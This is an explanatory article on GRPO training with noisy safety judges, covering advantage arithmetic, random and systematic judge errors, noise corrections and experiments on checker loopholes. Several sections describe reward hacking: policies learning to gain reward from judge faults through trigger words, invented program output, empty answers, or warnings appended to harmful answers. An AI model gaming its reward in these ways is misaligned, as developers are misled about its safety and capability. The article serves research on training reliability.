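# Noisy and Random Rewards in GRPO, and What They Mean for Safety Judges

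## How GRPO turns a safety judge's scores into training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning method for language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a scoring program or a second model rates them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. DeepSeek introduced the method in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) to improve mathematical reasoning. Developers also use it to train models to refuse dangerous requests. In that case, the scores usually come from a safety judge, a language model that rates whether an answer is safe and sometimes rates answers incorrectly.

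Some models improve at mathematics even when the scores used to train them are random. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of scoring errors, includes a case in which random scores added 21.4 points on a benchmark where correct scores added 29.1. So when a model becomes safer under an error-prone judge, the improvement alone does not show that the judge's verdicts caused it.

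### One training step

Reinforcement learning has its own word for the model in training, the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible answers. A step begins with a prompt $q$, to which the policy writes $G$ answers, $o_1$ to $o_G$. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per prompt; safety runs often use eight. The judge gives answer $i$ a score $r_i$, and GRPO converts the scores into advantages:

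$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

Here $m$ is the mean of the group's $G$ scores and $s$ is their standard deviation, so the advantage $A_i$ is how many standard deviations an answer's score is above or below the mean. Older methods trained a separate network to predict how well the policy would do on a prompt. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of memory. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer receives the same advantage. In a refusal, for example, the punctuation gets as much credit as the words that decline the request.

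The policy's parameters $\theta$ then move so as to increase an objective with one term for each token $t$ of each answer $i$:

$$F_{i,t}(\theta)=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ c_{i,t}A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

The ratio $\rho_{i,t}$ is the policy's current probability for that token divided by its probability when the policy generated the answer. The clipped ratio $c_{i,t}$ is the same number, except that values outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ are replaced by the nearer limit. $D_{i,t}$ is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, and $\beta$ is its weight. GRPO averages the terms over the tokens of each answer, then over the $G$ answers in the group, and then over the prompts.

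Clipping limits how much changing a token's probability can improve the training objective on one batch of answers. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and a token had a probability of 0.10. If the answer has a positive advantage, raising the token's probability above 0.12 brings no further improvement; if the advantage is negative, lowering it below 0.08 brings none. A bias in this limit towards tokens that are already likely is one proposed explanation for gains under random scores. The limit matters only when several updates reuse the same answers, because on the first update the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one is exactly 1. *DeepSeekMath* made a single update per batch. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026), a study of safety judges in GRPO, did the same, so its clipping range of 0.2 should never have had an effect. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning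 model, split each set of 8,192 answers into 16 successive updates, so the ratio could move away from 1 after the first.

The drift penalty compares the policy with a reference model, usually the model as it stood before reinforcement learning. With $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for the probabilities that the policy and the reference model give to the token, it is

$$D_{i,t}=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta}-1$$

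which is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04. The main runs of Lee and colleagues used 0.001, a fortieth of that, which leaves the judge's scores far more room to change the model.

### Eight answers to a harmful request

Suppose the policy answers a request for dangerous instructions eight times, refusing six times and complying twice. An error-free judge gives each refusal 1 and each harmful answer 0. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so a refusal has an advantage of 0.25/0.433 = 0.577 and a harmful answer has an advantage of −0.75/0.433 = −1.732. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) derives a shortcut for 0/1 scores. If $p$ is the share of answers scored 1, the advantage is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ for an answer scored 1 and $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$ for an answer scored 0.

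If the judge now marks one refusal as harmful, the mean falls to 0.625 and the standard deviation rises to 0.484. This kind of false alarm is realistic. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that OpenAI's moderation service flagged 34 answers from one model that a human labeller did not count as harmful. Of those, 32 were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons.

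| Answers | Score without error | Advantage | Score with one false alarm | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five refusals | 1 | +0.577 | 1 | +0.775 |
| The sixth refusal | 1 | +0.577 | 0 | −1.291 |
| Two harmful answers | 0 | −1.732 | 0 | −1.291 |

GRPO pushes the misjudged refusal down as much as each harmful answer. The six refusals together have a total advantage of 2.58, compared with 3.46 without the error, so training on this group still pushes the model towards refusing, at about three quarters of the original strength.

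### Silent groups

If all eight answers get the same score, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. (Implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero.) The group's scores then produce no update, whether the answers were all refusals or all harmful, although *SEAL* (2026) points out that the drift penalty can still move the model.

How often this happens depends on how consistent the policy already is. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the probability that a group of $G$ answers contains both safe and unsafe ones as $1-p^G-(1-p)^G$, where $p$ is now the policy's chance of answering safely. With eight answers, this probability is 90% when $p = 0.75$ and under 8% when $p = 0.99$.

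Both extremes occur in practice. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues with harmful prompts and 0/1 scores, all eight answers were unsafe in half of the groups, so the scores gave no training signal on the prompts that most needed correction. The training objective also included a bonus for varied output, and on hard prompts the unsafe answers became more varied but stayed about as common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports the same problem outside safety training, in a run with four answers per group where 69% of the groups gave no training signal.

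Judge errors can also cause an update in a group that should produce none. If the policy refuses all eight times and the judge wrongly flags one refusal as unsafe, the other seven get an advantage of +0.378 and the flagged one gets −2.646, a larger push than any in the table. All eight answers are equally safe, so the update can only favour some wordings of a refusal over others. This matters more as training succeeds. If a policy refuses 99% of the time and the judge's only mistake is to flag 2% of refusals at random, the formula above implies that about 8% of groups contain a real difference in safety. In nearly 14% of groups, a wrong flag alone would cause an update. Close to two thirds of the groups that change the model would therefore do so because of a judge error.

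### What the judge returns

A safety judge is either a general language model given a written question to answer or a guard classifier, a model trained specifically to label text as safe or unsafe. Some judges return a yes or no, which becomes a score of 0 or 1, and others return a probability. Lee and colleagues asked Jev, a commercial judge that returns probabilities, whether an answer contained content that "meaningfully helps cause harm to people, property, or society", and used one minus the probability of a yes as the score. For comparison, they also rounded Jev's output to 0 or 1. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, 92% of the harmful-prompt groups were silent with rounded scores and 70–75% with unrounded scores.

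Probabilities let more groups produce an update, but not always for a good reason. Shifting or rescaling all the scores in a group leaves the advantages unchanged, so six answers at 0.99 and two at 0.97 receive exactly the same advantages as the errorless group in the table. A difference of 0.02 in the judge's confidence about two harmless refusals can therefore carry as much weight as the difference between a refusal and a set of instructions. Lee and colleagues describe the 0/1 signal as oversized because scores in a non-silent group had a standard deviation of about 0.41 early in training, compared with 0.06 with probabilities. However, their runs divide by that standard deviation, which puts both signals on the same scale. The two signals differ in how many groups produce an update and how large a difference between answers is needed to produce one.

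Some designs are more elaborate. *Learning When to Act or Refuse* (2026), which studies models that operate software tools, has the judge compare every pair among four answers and add up each answer's wins, counting a tie as half a point. It does this because one coarse label per answer left too many groups without a training signal. In *SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a language model grades each answer to a harmful prompt on four points, including whether it is free of malicious content and whether it offers useful advice, using guidelines that a different model wrote for that prompt.

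Whatever scores the judge returns, a model trained only on harmful prompts can earn high rewards by refusing everything. Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) saw this early on in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*. The reward quickly reached its maximum, the answers got shorter, and the model began to refuse harmless requests too. Developers therefore add prompts that should be answered and score them differently. The pool of 12,000 prompts in *Jev-as-a-Reward* was 40% harmful, 30% borderline (harmless, but similar to harmful ones) and 30% general instructions. On the harmful prompts the score depended on harm; on all the others it was one minus the probability that the answer was a refusal. Since each group contains answers to only one prompt, GRPO never compares a refusal of a harmful request with a refusal of a harmless one. The balance between refusing harmful requests and answering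 harmless ones therefore depends on the mix of prompts and the choice of scores.

### How researchers measure the result

Tests, like the training prompts, include both harmful and harmless requests. The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model answers harmfully. HarmBench (2024), a standard collection, lists 510 harmful behaviours and comes with its own classifier for judging answers. Many studies use only part of it; Lee and colleagues use 300 behaviours. StrongREJECT has 313 harmful prompts and its own grader. Other tests measure over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. XSTest contains 250 safe prompts that a model may mistake for dangerous ones. For OR-Bench, language models rewrote harmful prompts so that they still sound toxic but ask for nothing harmful. Its hard subset has 1,319 prompts.

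A model's rate of harmful answers and its rate of refusing safe prompts can each mislead on their own. When Chen and colleagues applied ordinary GRPO to an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the share of harmful answers on HarmBench fell from 52% to 19%, but refusals of XSTest's safe prompts rose from 0.4% to 25.6%.

The attack success rate also depends on the evaluator. Wan and colleagues gave the same 520 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, collected under an automated attack, to several evaluators. HarmBench's classifier counted 1.9% as harmful, their human labeller 5.0%, and OpenAI's moderation service 7.7%. Small differences between two trained models therefore mean little unless a second evaluator also finds them.

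### Mathematics has an answer key

*DeepSeek-R1* describes a training pipeline that uses both kinds of scoring. For mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed format, and a simple rule compared it with the known solution. The developers did not use learned judges for reasoning tasks because they had seen models exploit such judges in long training runs. They had no such rule for safety, so they trained a reward model on 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe under written guidelines, and used its output as the score.

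Scoring can be wrong even with an answer key. A program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2", and Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of answers that were mathematically identical to the key. But these are clear errors, since anyone can work out that 0.5 equals 1/2, and researchers can measure how often a checker fails.

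Disputes about safety often can't be settled this way. Kim and colleagues observe that a mathematics problem usually has one correct answer, while a harmful request has many acceptable responses, from a flat refusal to careful advice. People also disagree about which responses are unacceptable. Two annotators who labelled 200 answers for Lee and colleagues under shared guidelines reached a Cohen's kappa of only 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. This somewhat overstates their disagreement, because kappa can be low despite frequent agreement when nearly all the answers are harmless, and the two gave the same label to about 85% of the answers they both judged. But they disagreed most often about answers that Jev had passed with confidence and another guard model had flagged, where a human ruling would have been most useful.

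Automated evaluators differ in the same way, often because of their design. Some that Wan and colleagues tested count any answer that does not refuse, while others count only output that could plausibly cause harm. A safety judge's error rate is always relative to one such standard, so changing the standard can change the error rate even if the judge's verdicts stay the same.

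## Random judge errors and how much of them GRPO tolerates

Once a developer has set a standard of harm, a judge that returns 0 or 1 can err by passing a harmful answer or flagging a harmless one. Let $a$ be the share of harmful answers it passes and $b$ the share of harmless answers it flags. Its errors are random if nothing else about an answer changes these rates. For example, it would pass harmful poems as often as harmful recipes, and flag curt refusals as often as friendly ones. Real judges do not err this evenly, but random error is the case for which the theory has been worked out, and most of the reassuring experiments on noisy scores concern it.

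### Why random errors shrink the signal

Write $y_i$ for the score that answer $i$ deserves, 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it is harmful. A harmless answer receives a 1 with probability $1-b$ and a harmful one with probability $a$, so the expected score is

$$\mathbb{E}[r_i \mid y_i] = a + (1-a-b)\,y_i = a + J y_i$$

$J$ is Youden's index, which statisticians also use to rate diagnostic tests. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge that passes harmful and harmless answers equally often, and negative for a judge that passes harmful answers more often than harmless ones.

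GRPO then subtracts the group's mean score, which on average is $a + J\bar y$, where $\bar y$ is the share of harmless answers in the group. The $a$ cancels and leaves $J(y_i - \bar y)$, which is the signal from a perfect judge multiplied by $J$. So leniency alone does no damage. The strength of the signal depends on how much more often the judge passes harmless answers than harmful ones.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, and the errors change that too. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out the combined effect. If $h$ is the share of the policy's answers that are harmful, the judge passes a share $q = (1-b) - Jh$ of all answers, and the scores have a standard deviation of $s = \sqrt{q(1-q)}$. The average advantage of a harmless answer then exceeds that of a harmful one by

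$$\frac{J}{s}$$

To get from this gap to a prediction about training, Rad and colleagues treat a prompt as a choice between a few kinds of answer, some good and some bad, and follow the average effect of many small updates. In the simplest version, with one kind of each and a learning rate $\eta$, the share of bad answers changes at the rate

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{s}\,h^2(1-h)^2$$

Everything on the right except $J$ and the minus sign is positive, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of change. When $J$ is positive, bad answers die out. When it is zero, the scores push the policy in no particular direction, although some real models still improve. When it is negative, bad answers take over. The paper describes the first case as "rate, not fate", meaning that errors delay the result but do not change it. It reports a test in which Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model from Alibaba,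 was trained to write Python programs with deliberately corrupted scores. Accuracy on new problems rose when $J$ was positive and fell when it was negative.

The slogan holds for a prompt only if the policy sometimes produces a good answer to it. Otherwise $h$ is 1, the right-hand side is zero, and even a perfect judge cannot help. The factor $h^2(1-h)^2$ also makes progress slow when nearly all answers are bad or nearly all are good, and safety training usually ends up in the second situation.

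### When harmful answers become rare

The table applies the formula to a judge that passes 20% of harmful answers and flags 10% of harmless ones, so $J = 0.70$. The two cases are early training, when 30% of answers are harmful, and late training, when 1% are. The results are calculated rather than measured.

| | 30% of answers harmful | 1% of answers harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage gap with a perfect judge | 2.18 | 10.05 |
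| Advantage gap with this judge | 1.51 | 2.26 |
| Share of flagged answers that are really harmful | 77% | 7% |

Early in training, the judge's errors remove about 30% of the signal, roughly what you would expect from $J$. Late in training, they remove more than three quarters of it. With a perfect judge, the scores hardly vary once harm is rare, and dividing by their tiny standard deviation magnifies the effect of each harmful answer. This judge's false alarms prevent that magnification by keeping the standard deviation near 0.3 however safe the policy becomes.

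The first two rows overstate how much the judge's errors weaken the average push towards safety at commonly used group sizes, because the formula assumes a group large enough for its mean and standard deviation to be stable. In a group of eight, a single harmful answer's advantage is at most 3.02 below that of the other seven, so even a perfect judge cannot produce a gap of 10. Averaged over all possible groups of eight at 1% harm, the gap is about 2.6 with a perfect judge and 1.6 with this one.

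The last row is more worrying, and it does not depend on group size. When 1% of answers are harmful, the judge flags 107 out of 1,000, and 99 of those are harmless. Because the errors are random, the pushes from those 99 flags favour no particular kind of answer and cancel out in the long run, but over a limited number of updates they add a lot of random movement to a small real signal. A judge that was good enough at the start of training can therefore be too noisy by the end, even if its error rates stay the same.

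$J$ hides this because it adds the two error rates. A judge that misses 30% of harmful answers but never raises a false alarm has a $J$ of 0.70, and so does one that catches every harmful answer but flags 30% of harmless ones. If 1% of answers are harmful, every flag from the first judge is correct, compared with only about 3% of flags from the second. Rad and colleagues derive that the remaining share of bad answers eventually falls as the inverse square of training time if the judge raises no false alarms, but only as the inverse of training time if it raises any. Cutting that share to a tenth late in training therefore takes ten times as long with false alarms, instead of about three times as long without them.

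On problems where most answers are bad, false passes obscure the real signal more than false alarms do. This may explain the results of a code experiment by Rad and colleagues at $J = 0.3$, in which the run with mostly false passes ended at 14.6 and the run with mostly false alarms at 16.0. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports these figures beside a clean score of 20.8, and concludes from such results that false passes do more harm at equal $J$. For a policy that already refuses nearly every harmful request, the arithmetic suggests that false alarms do more harm, at least while the errors are random.

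### Experiments with flipped scores

The most cited result on noise tolerance comes from Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems, scoring a correct final answer 1 and any other answer 0. They then reversed the scores on a randomly chosen share of the questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a test of 500 competition problems, started at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with clean scores and at 72.02% with scores reversed on 40% of questions. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, training collapsed.

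Two features of the experiment's design limit what it shows about GRPO with a safety judge. It used PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), an older method that needs a separate network. Each reversal also applied to all four answers to a question at once. In a batch of 128 questions, a clear majority (about 77) still push the policy the right way, and 51 push it the wrong way.

The tolerance also depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B fell to 0% on MATH-500 with only 30% of questions reversed, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts nothing worse than slow learning. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability before training. Another of their experiments also suggests that the starting model matters a great deal. They stopped checking answers and rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for using any of 40 phrases such as "we know that", and it peaked at 70.21% before its answers grew too long to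 finish. This reward carried no information about correctness but came within two points of the 40% run, so that run is weak evidence that the model was learning from the scores that remained correct.

Their other test is closer to safety because it used learned judges on open-ended requests. They trained three reward models to predict which of two responses people had found more helpful, and the models were right 85%, 75% and 65% of the time. Since each pair contained one better and one worse response, these accuracies correspond to a $J$ of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. GPT-4o then compared the resulting policies on 200 requests. The policy trained with the 85% judge beat the one trained with the 75% judge by a net 4% of comparisons, and the one trained with the 65% judge by about 25%. The weakest judge's scores also clustered around 0.5, so its error rate may not be the only reason its policy did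 worse.

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) used GRPO itself and varied how the errors were spread within a group. Their main policy was Qwen3-8B, and the task was a set of 374 short Python problems with three unit tests each. They scored each program by the share of tests it passed. They sampled 16 answers per prompt and reversed either the whole group's results at once or each answer's results independently.

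Whole-group reversals did little damage at rates up to 30%. Averaged over two late checkpoints, the clean runs scored 0.890 on 90 held-out problems, where 1 would mean passing every test. Reversing up to 20% of groups lowered the score by less than one point out of 100, reversing 30% lowered it by 2.0 points, and reversing 40% lowered it by 8.4. With three to six runs per setting, the smaller losses are within the uncertainty. At 20%, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

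Independent errors lowered scores more than whole-group reversals did. At a 10% error rate, the best score fell from 0.900 to 0.891 with whole-group reversals, to 0.864 with reversals of single answers, and to 0.854 with reversals of single test results. A second model, GLM4-9B, also had larger drops with both kinds of independent error than with whole-group reversals, though most of these settings had only one or two runs. These results contradict Lv and colleagues, who had assumed that reversing single answers would only slow training and left such errors out.

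Reversing all the scores in a group turns each $r_i$ into $1-r_i$, which only changes the sign of every advantage. If this happens with probability $f$, the average advantage is $(1-2f)$ times the correct one. A group in which every answer is correct still produces no update, because all the scores change together. Independent errors do more damage because they can rearrange the ranking within a group and cause updates in groups that should produce none. The chance of such an unwanted update is 81% for 16 correct answers with a 10% error rate, and 57% for eight harmless refusals with a judge that has 10% random false alarms. A safety judge that reads answers one at a time makes independent errors, so the figures of 40% from Lv and colleagues and 20% from Plesner and colleagues are poor guides to how much error is tolerable from such a judge.

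*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest losses, from runs that flipped the scores of individual answers. Most of the runs used Dr. GRPO, a variant that subtracts the group's mean but does not divide by the standard deviation. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Qwen3-0.6B reached 74.3% with clean scores, 69.4% with 10% false passes and 20% false alarms, and 48.4% with 40% false passes and 50% false alarms. Llama-3.2-1B lost 30.7 points at the highest rates. On a harder set of problems, with 30% false passes and 40% false alarms, Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points and Qwen3-4B lost 27.4. The paper's one comparison between clean and flipped scores with ordinary GRPO showed a loss of 2.7 points at 20% false passes and 10% false alarms.

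### Why some losses are small and others large

| Study | Policy and method | What the errors affected | J | Clean score | Noisy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lv and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | 40% of questions | 0.2 | 75.9 | 72.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 30% of groups | 0.4 | 90.0 | 88.0 |
| Plesner and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, GRPO | 10% of single answers | 0.8 | 90.0 | 86.4 |
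| El Mansouri and colleagues | Qwen3-0.6B, Dr. GRPO | Single answers, 10% false passes and 20% false alarms | 0.7 | 74.3 | 69.4 |
| El Mansouri and colleagues | Llama-3.2-1B, Dr. GRPO | Single answers, 40% false passes and 50% false alarms | 0.1 | 65.7 | 35.0 |

(The first three rows give the best checkpoint and the last two the final one.)

The runs do not line up by the fourth column, as they would if only $J$ mattered. This is partly because the types of error differ. In the runs of Plesner and colleagues, which share a model, a task and a method, errors on 10% of single answers lowered the score by 3.6 points, while errors on 30% of whole groups lowered it by only 2.0, although $J$ was twice as high for the single answers. The title *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* and a loss of 30.7 points are easier to reconcile because they describe different types of error. But the type of error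 cannot explain everything, since Llama-3.2-3B lost only 0.2 points to errors on single answers at a $J$ of 0.3.

Training budget also matters, because even if errors only delay learning, a run that stops early will score lower. The runs of Plesner and colleagues were long for such a small dataset. At 48 prompts per step for about 260 steps, the policy saw each problem around 33 times, with errors drawn anew each time. If scores are reversed 30% of the time, a given problem has about a 1% chance of having its scores reversed on most visits. At 40%, that chance is about 12%, which is consistent with the sharp drop between those two settings. Rad and colleagues went through their data only twice, and their noisy runs at $J=0.3$ finished several points behind the clean one.

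The drift penalty is a third possible cause. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that when a penalty holds the policy near a reference model, random errors lower the level at which training settles, however long it runs. The errors weaken the reward signal, so the penalty keeps the policy closer to the reference model. In their model, the final odds of a good answer are the reference model's odds multiplied by $\exp(J/\beta s)$, where $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty.

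For Dr. GRPO, which does not divide by $s$, the factor becomes $\exp(J/\beta)$. If the reference model answers a prompt correctly half the time and $\beta$ is 0.04, the weight in *DeepSeekMath*, training settles above 99.9% at $J=0.3$ and at about 92% at $J=0.1$. The losses of 27 and 31 points at those values are far larger, so a penalty of this size would explain only a small part of them. Too few updates, or the random movement that the errors add, seem more likely causes. The lack of clipping may also have contributed. Gupta and Joshi note that the main runs did not use it, and that restoring it in a short test raised a noisy run by about 6 points. Some of the spread between models is probably chance, since Llama-3.2-3B did slightly better at $J=0.3$ than at $J=0.7$, which no theory of noise predicts.

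$J$ is also an imperfect guide to training speed. Rad and colleagues estimate that a judge with $J=0.5$ needs about twice as many steps as a perfect one. But Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each update according to the size of recent ones. Plesner and colleagues point out that halving the average signal therefore does not halve the step. The steps stay a similar size but contain less signal and more noise.

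### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows $a$ and $b$, it is possible to undo the bias. El Mansouri and colleagues replace each score with

$$\hat r_i = \frac{r_i - a}{1-a-b}$$

whose average is exactly the score the answer deserved. In ordinary GRPO this accomplishes nothing, because the advantages stay the same when all the scores in a group shift or stretch together. The correction therefore has to change the normalisation too. For GRPO, they estimate what the standard deviation would have been with clean scores and divide by that. In their test, correcting the scores alone left accuracy at 75.4%, against 75.7% with no correction. Adding the new divisor raised it to 77.9%, close to the clean 78.4%.

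Dr. GRPO can use the corrected scores without a new divisor. When all prompts share a single pair of error rates, the correction is the same as dividing every advantage by $J$. This offsets the weaker signal and gives the reward more weight against the drift penalty. It adds no information about which answers are good, and it magnifies the judge's mistakes as much as its correct verdicts. Still, the gains in the flipped-score tests were substantial. For example, Qwen3-0.6B improved from 65.9% to 70.6% with 20% false passes and 30% false alarms. In one case the corrected run beat the clean one by more than 5 points. The correction can't explain that by restoring the clean signal, which is the most it can do. Variation between runs is as plausible an explanation as the paper's proposed regularising effect.

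*Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and Liu, 2025) proposes two corrections. The "backward" correction resembles the formula above. It needs both error rates and becomes unstable as $J$ approaches zero, because it divides by $J$. The "forward" correction needs only the false-alarm rate $b$. That can be enough because, if each passed answer gets a weight of $b$ and each flagged answer a weight of $b-1$, good answers average exactly zero and bad ones average $-J$. The policy then moves away from bad answers whatever the false-pass rate is, as long as $J$ is positive.

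According to Gupta and Joshi, Cai and colleagues estimate the false-alarm rate during training by sending about 10% of the answers that a rule-based checker rejects to a small second model. With real checkers, the gain over the plain rule was 1.2 to 2.8 points. Without correction, noise could also hurt performance outside the training task. Llama-3.2-3B's score on a set of science questions fell from 73.9 to 43.9.

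The hard part is learning the error rates. According to a bound from El Mansouri and colleagues, estimating $J$ to within 10% with 95% confidence requires about 1,800 labelled good answers and 1,800 labelled bad ones for a judge with $J=0.7$. A developer whose policy gives harmful answers 1% of the time would have to collect about 180,000 answers to find 1,800 harmful ones. The developer would then need labels that people agree on, which the two annotators in *Jev-as-a-Reward* could not supply.

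For mathematics, El Mansouri and colleagues avoided the shortage by altering numbers in correct solutions to make wrong ones. They used these to measure the error rates of two existing reward models, and correcting for those rates gained between 2.3 and 6.7 points on GSM8K. But the measured rates were a poor guide to how well each judge worked in training. Before correction, the judge with the higher $J$ (0.59, against 0.46) produced the worse policy in all three comparisons, once by more than 11 points. Either the altered solutions were unlike the mistakes the policies made, or the judges' errors were not random.

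All these corrections assume random errors. Gupta and Joshi report that the forward correction failed, even with the true error rates, when the wrong labels came from the model's own mistakes. Nobody has tested either method against errors that a policy can learn to exploit. Plesner and colleagues may have seen a policy exploit such errors when they replaced their unit tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the policy peaked at 0.871, not far below the clean 0.900. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 early in training and then got worse, while the judge's scores kept rising.

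## Systematic errors and the mistakes safety judges make

When a judge has a positive J and errs at random, its average score can rise only if the share of good answers rises. The small language-model judge that Plesner and colleagues tried must have made errors that were not random, since its scores kept rising while the policy got worse. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) calls an error systematic if it depends on a property of the prompt or the answer, such as its language or whether it contains a certain word. A policy can learn to produce or avoid such a property, but it can't influence random errors.

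Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false pass exploitable if the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. The trigger has to be something the policy controls. If a judge misses harm in answers about medicine, the error is systematic, but the policy can't get more reward by changing the subject because it doesn't choose its prompts. If the judge instead misses harm in any answer that ends with a warning, the policy can add a warning to every answer.

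### Two judges with the same J

Suppose two judges each pass 20% of harmful answers and flag 10% of harmless ones, so both have a J of 0.70. The first makes its mistakes at random. The second passes every harmful answer that ends with a warning, which is a fifth of the policy's harmful answers, and catches all the others.

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Average score, random errors | Average score, systematic errors |
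|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 70% | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Harmful, no warning | 24% | 0.2 | 0 |
| Harmful, with a warning | 6% | 0.2 | 1 |

Both judges give an average score of 0.69. With random errors, only harmless answers score above that average. With systematic errors, a harmful answer with a warning gets the highest score, and GRPO reinforces it more than a harmless answer.

Harm still falls at first under the second judge, because harmful answers without a warning are common and score 0. As they disappear, the warned answers make up a growing share of the remaining harm, and the judge's false-pass rate climbs from 20% towards 100%. J ends at −0.1, and the theory of Rad and colleagues predicts that bad answers take over when J is negative. A developer who measured J only at the start, or who stopped while harm was still falling, would miss this. If the judge never raised a false alarm, harmless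 answers would score 1, the same as the warned ones, J would end at 0, and training would not push the remaining harm up or down.

### Errors inserted into an arithmetic checker

Egashira and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by adding them to a checker that was otherwise always right. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for up to 500 steps each, using a close variant of GRPO with four answers per problem. The table gives each model's accuracy on 500 new problems, in percent.

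| Error in the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Passes a random half of wrong answers | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Passes answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes any answer containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Rejects right answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2 | 93.0 |

Qwen's score fell by 3.4 points when the checker passed a random half of all wrong answers. It fell by 85 points when the checker passed wrong answers containing one particular word, even though few answers contained that word at the start of training and the checker's initial J was therefore higher than with random errors.

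The two words had different effects because each led the model to answer in a different way. Models rewarded for "Certainly" put the word in front of their normal working, most of which was still correct. Nearly every answer then received the full reward, which left little signal for further improvement. Models rewarded for "python" wrote something that looked like a program and made up its output.

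To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger $t$ as

$$C(t)=\frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i\in S_t}A_i^*$$

where $S_t$ is the set of answers that contain the trigger and $A_i^*$ is the advantage that an error-free checker would give answer $i$. It is positive if answers with the trigger tend to be better than the rest of their group. They then trained OLMo3-7B 51 times with different three-word phrases as triggers. Common phrases with a negative conditional advantage led to collapse, and phrases with a positive one to a stall.

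Rare phrases with a negative conditional advantage mostly disappeared during training. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage (−0.13 and −0.14), but "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of answers before training and "let me verify" in 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" produced a policy that repeated its instructions and solved 2% of problems, while rewarding "let me verify" produced one that solved 89%.

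A trigger also has to work reliably for a model to exploit it. When the checker rewarded "python" only 80% of the time, training was much slower but did not collapse completely, and at 50% neither model exploited the word. This is probably because correct answers always earned 1, so using a trigger worth 0.8 or 0.5 on average eventually earned less than answering correctly. If a safety judge raised many false alarms, a less reliable trigger would be enough, because harmless answers would also earn less than 1 on average.

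A checker with fewer false passes sometimes produced a worse policy. One checker accepted answers that were somewhat too high or too low, while another accepted errors in only one direction. The one-sided checker accepted half the range of wrong answers and so started with a higher J, but training with it produced worse policies, especially with OLMo3-7B. Egashira and colleagues suggest that it pushed the model towards consistent over- or underestimates, whereas errors in both directions balanced out.

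Systematic false alarms did much less damage, because the models learned to avoid them. A checker that rejected every correct answer in English gave almost no useful signal at first, but Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved. OLMo added repetitive English words that confused the language detector. If a judge rejects every answer on some subject, the policy can't avoid the rejections by changing its answers. Every answer in a group gets the same reward, so the policy learns nothing about the subject.

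Whether an error is exploitable depends on the policy as well as the judge. Another model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, never wrote "python" in training, so the checker that ruined the other two models did not harm it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied the rate at which the starting policy produced each loophole by the rate at which the judge wrongly passed it. The loophole with the largest product was the first one exploited in all 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, while the false-pass rate alone identified the first one in six. Real judges have loopholes that nobody planted, and Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to satisfy language-model judges with empty answers.

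Using a correct checker on every tenth step was enough to turn a stall into a delay. But preventing the "python" collapse took a correct checker on every second step, and even then the models usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct work. The experiments used hand-made errors in arithmetic, and a real judge may have many faults that interact. The three outcomes (delay, stall and collapse) also appeared in a 32-billion-parameter model.

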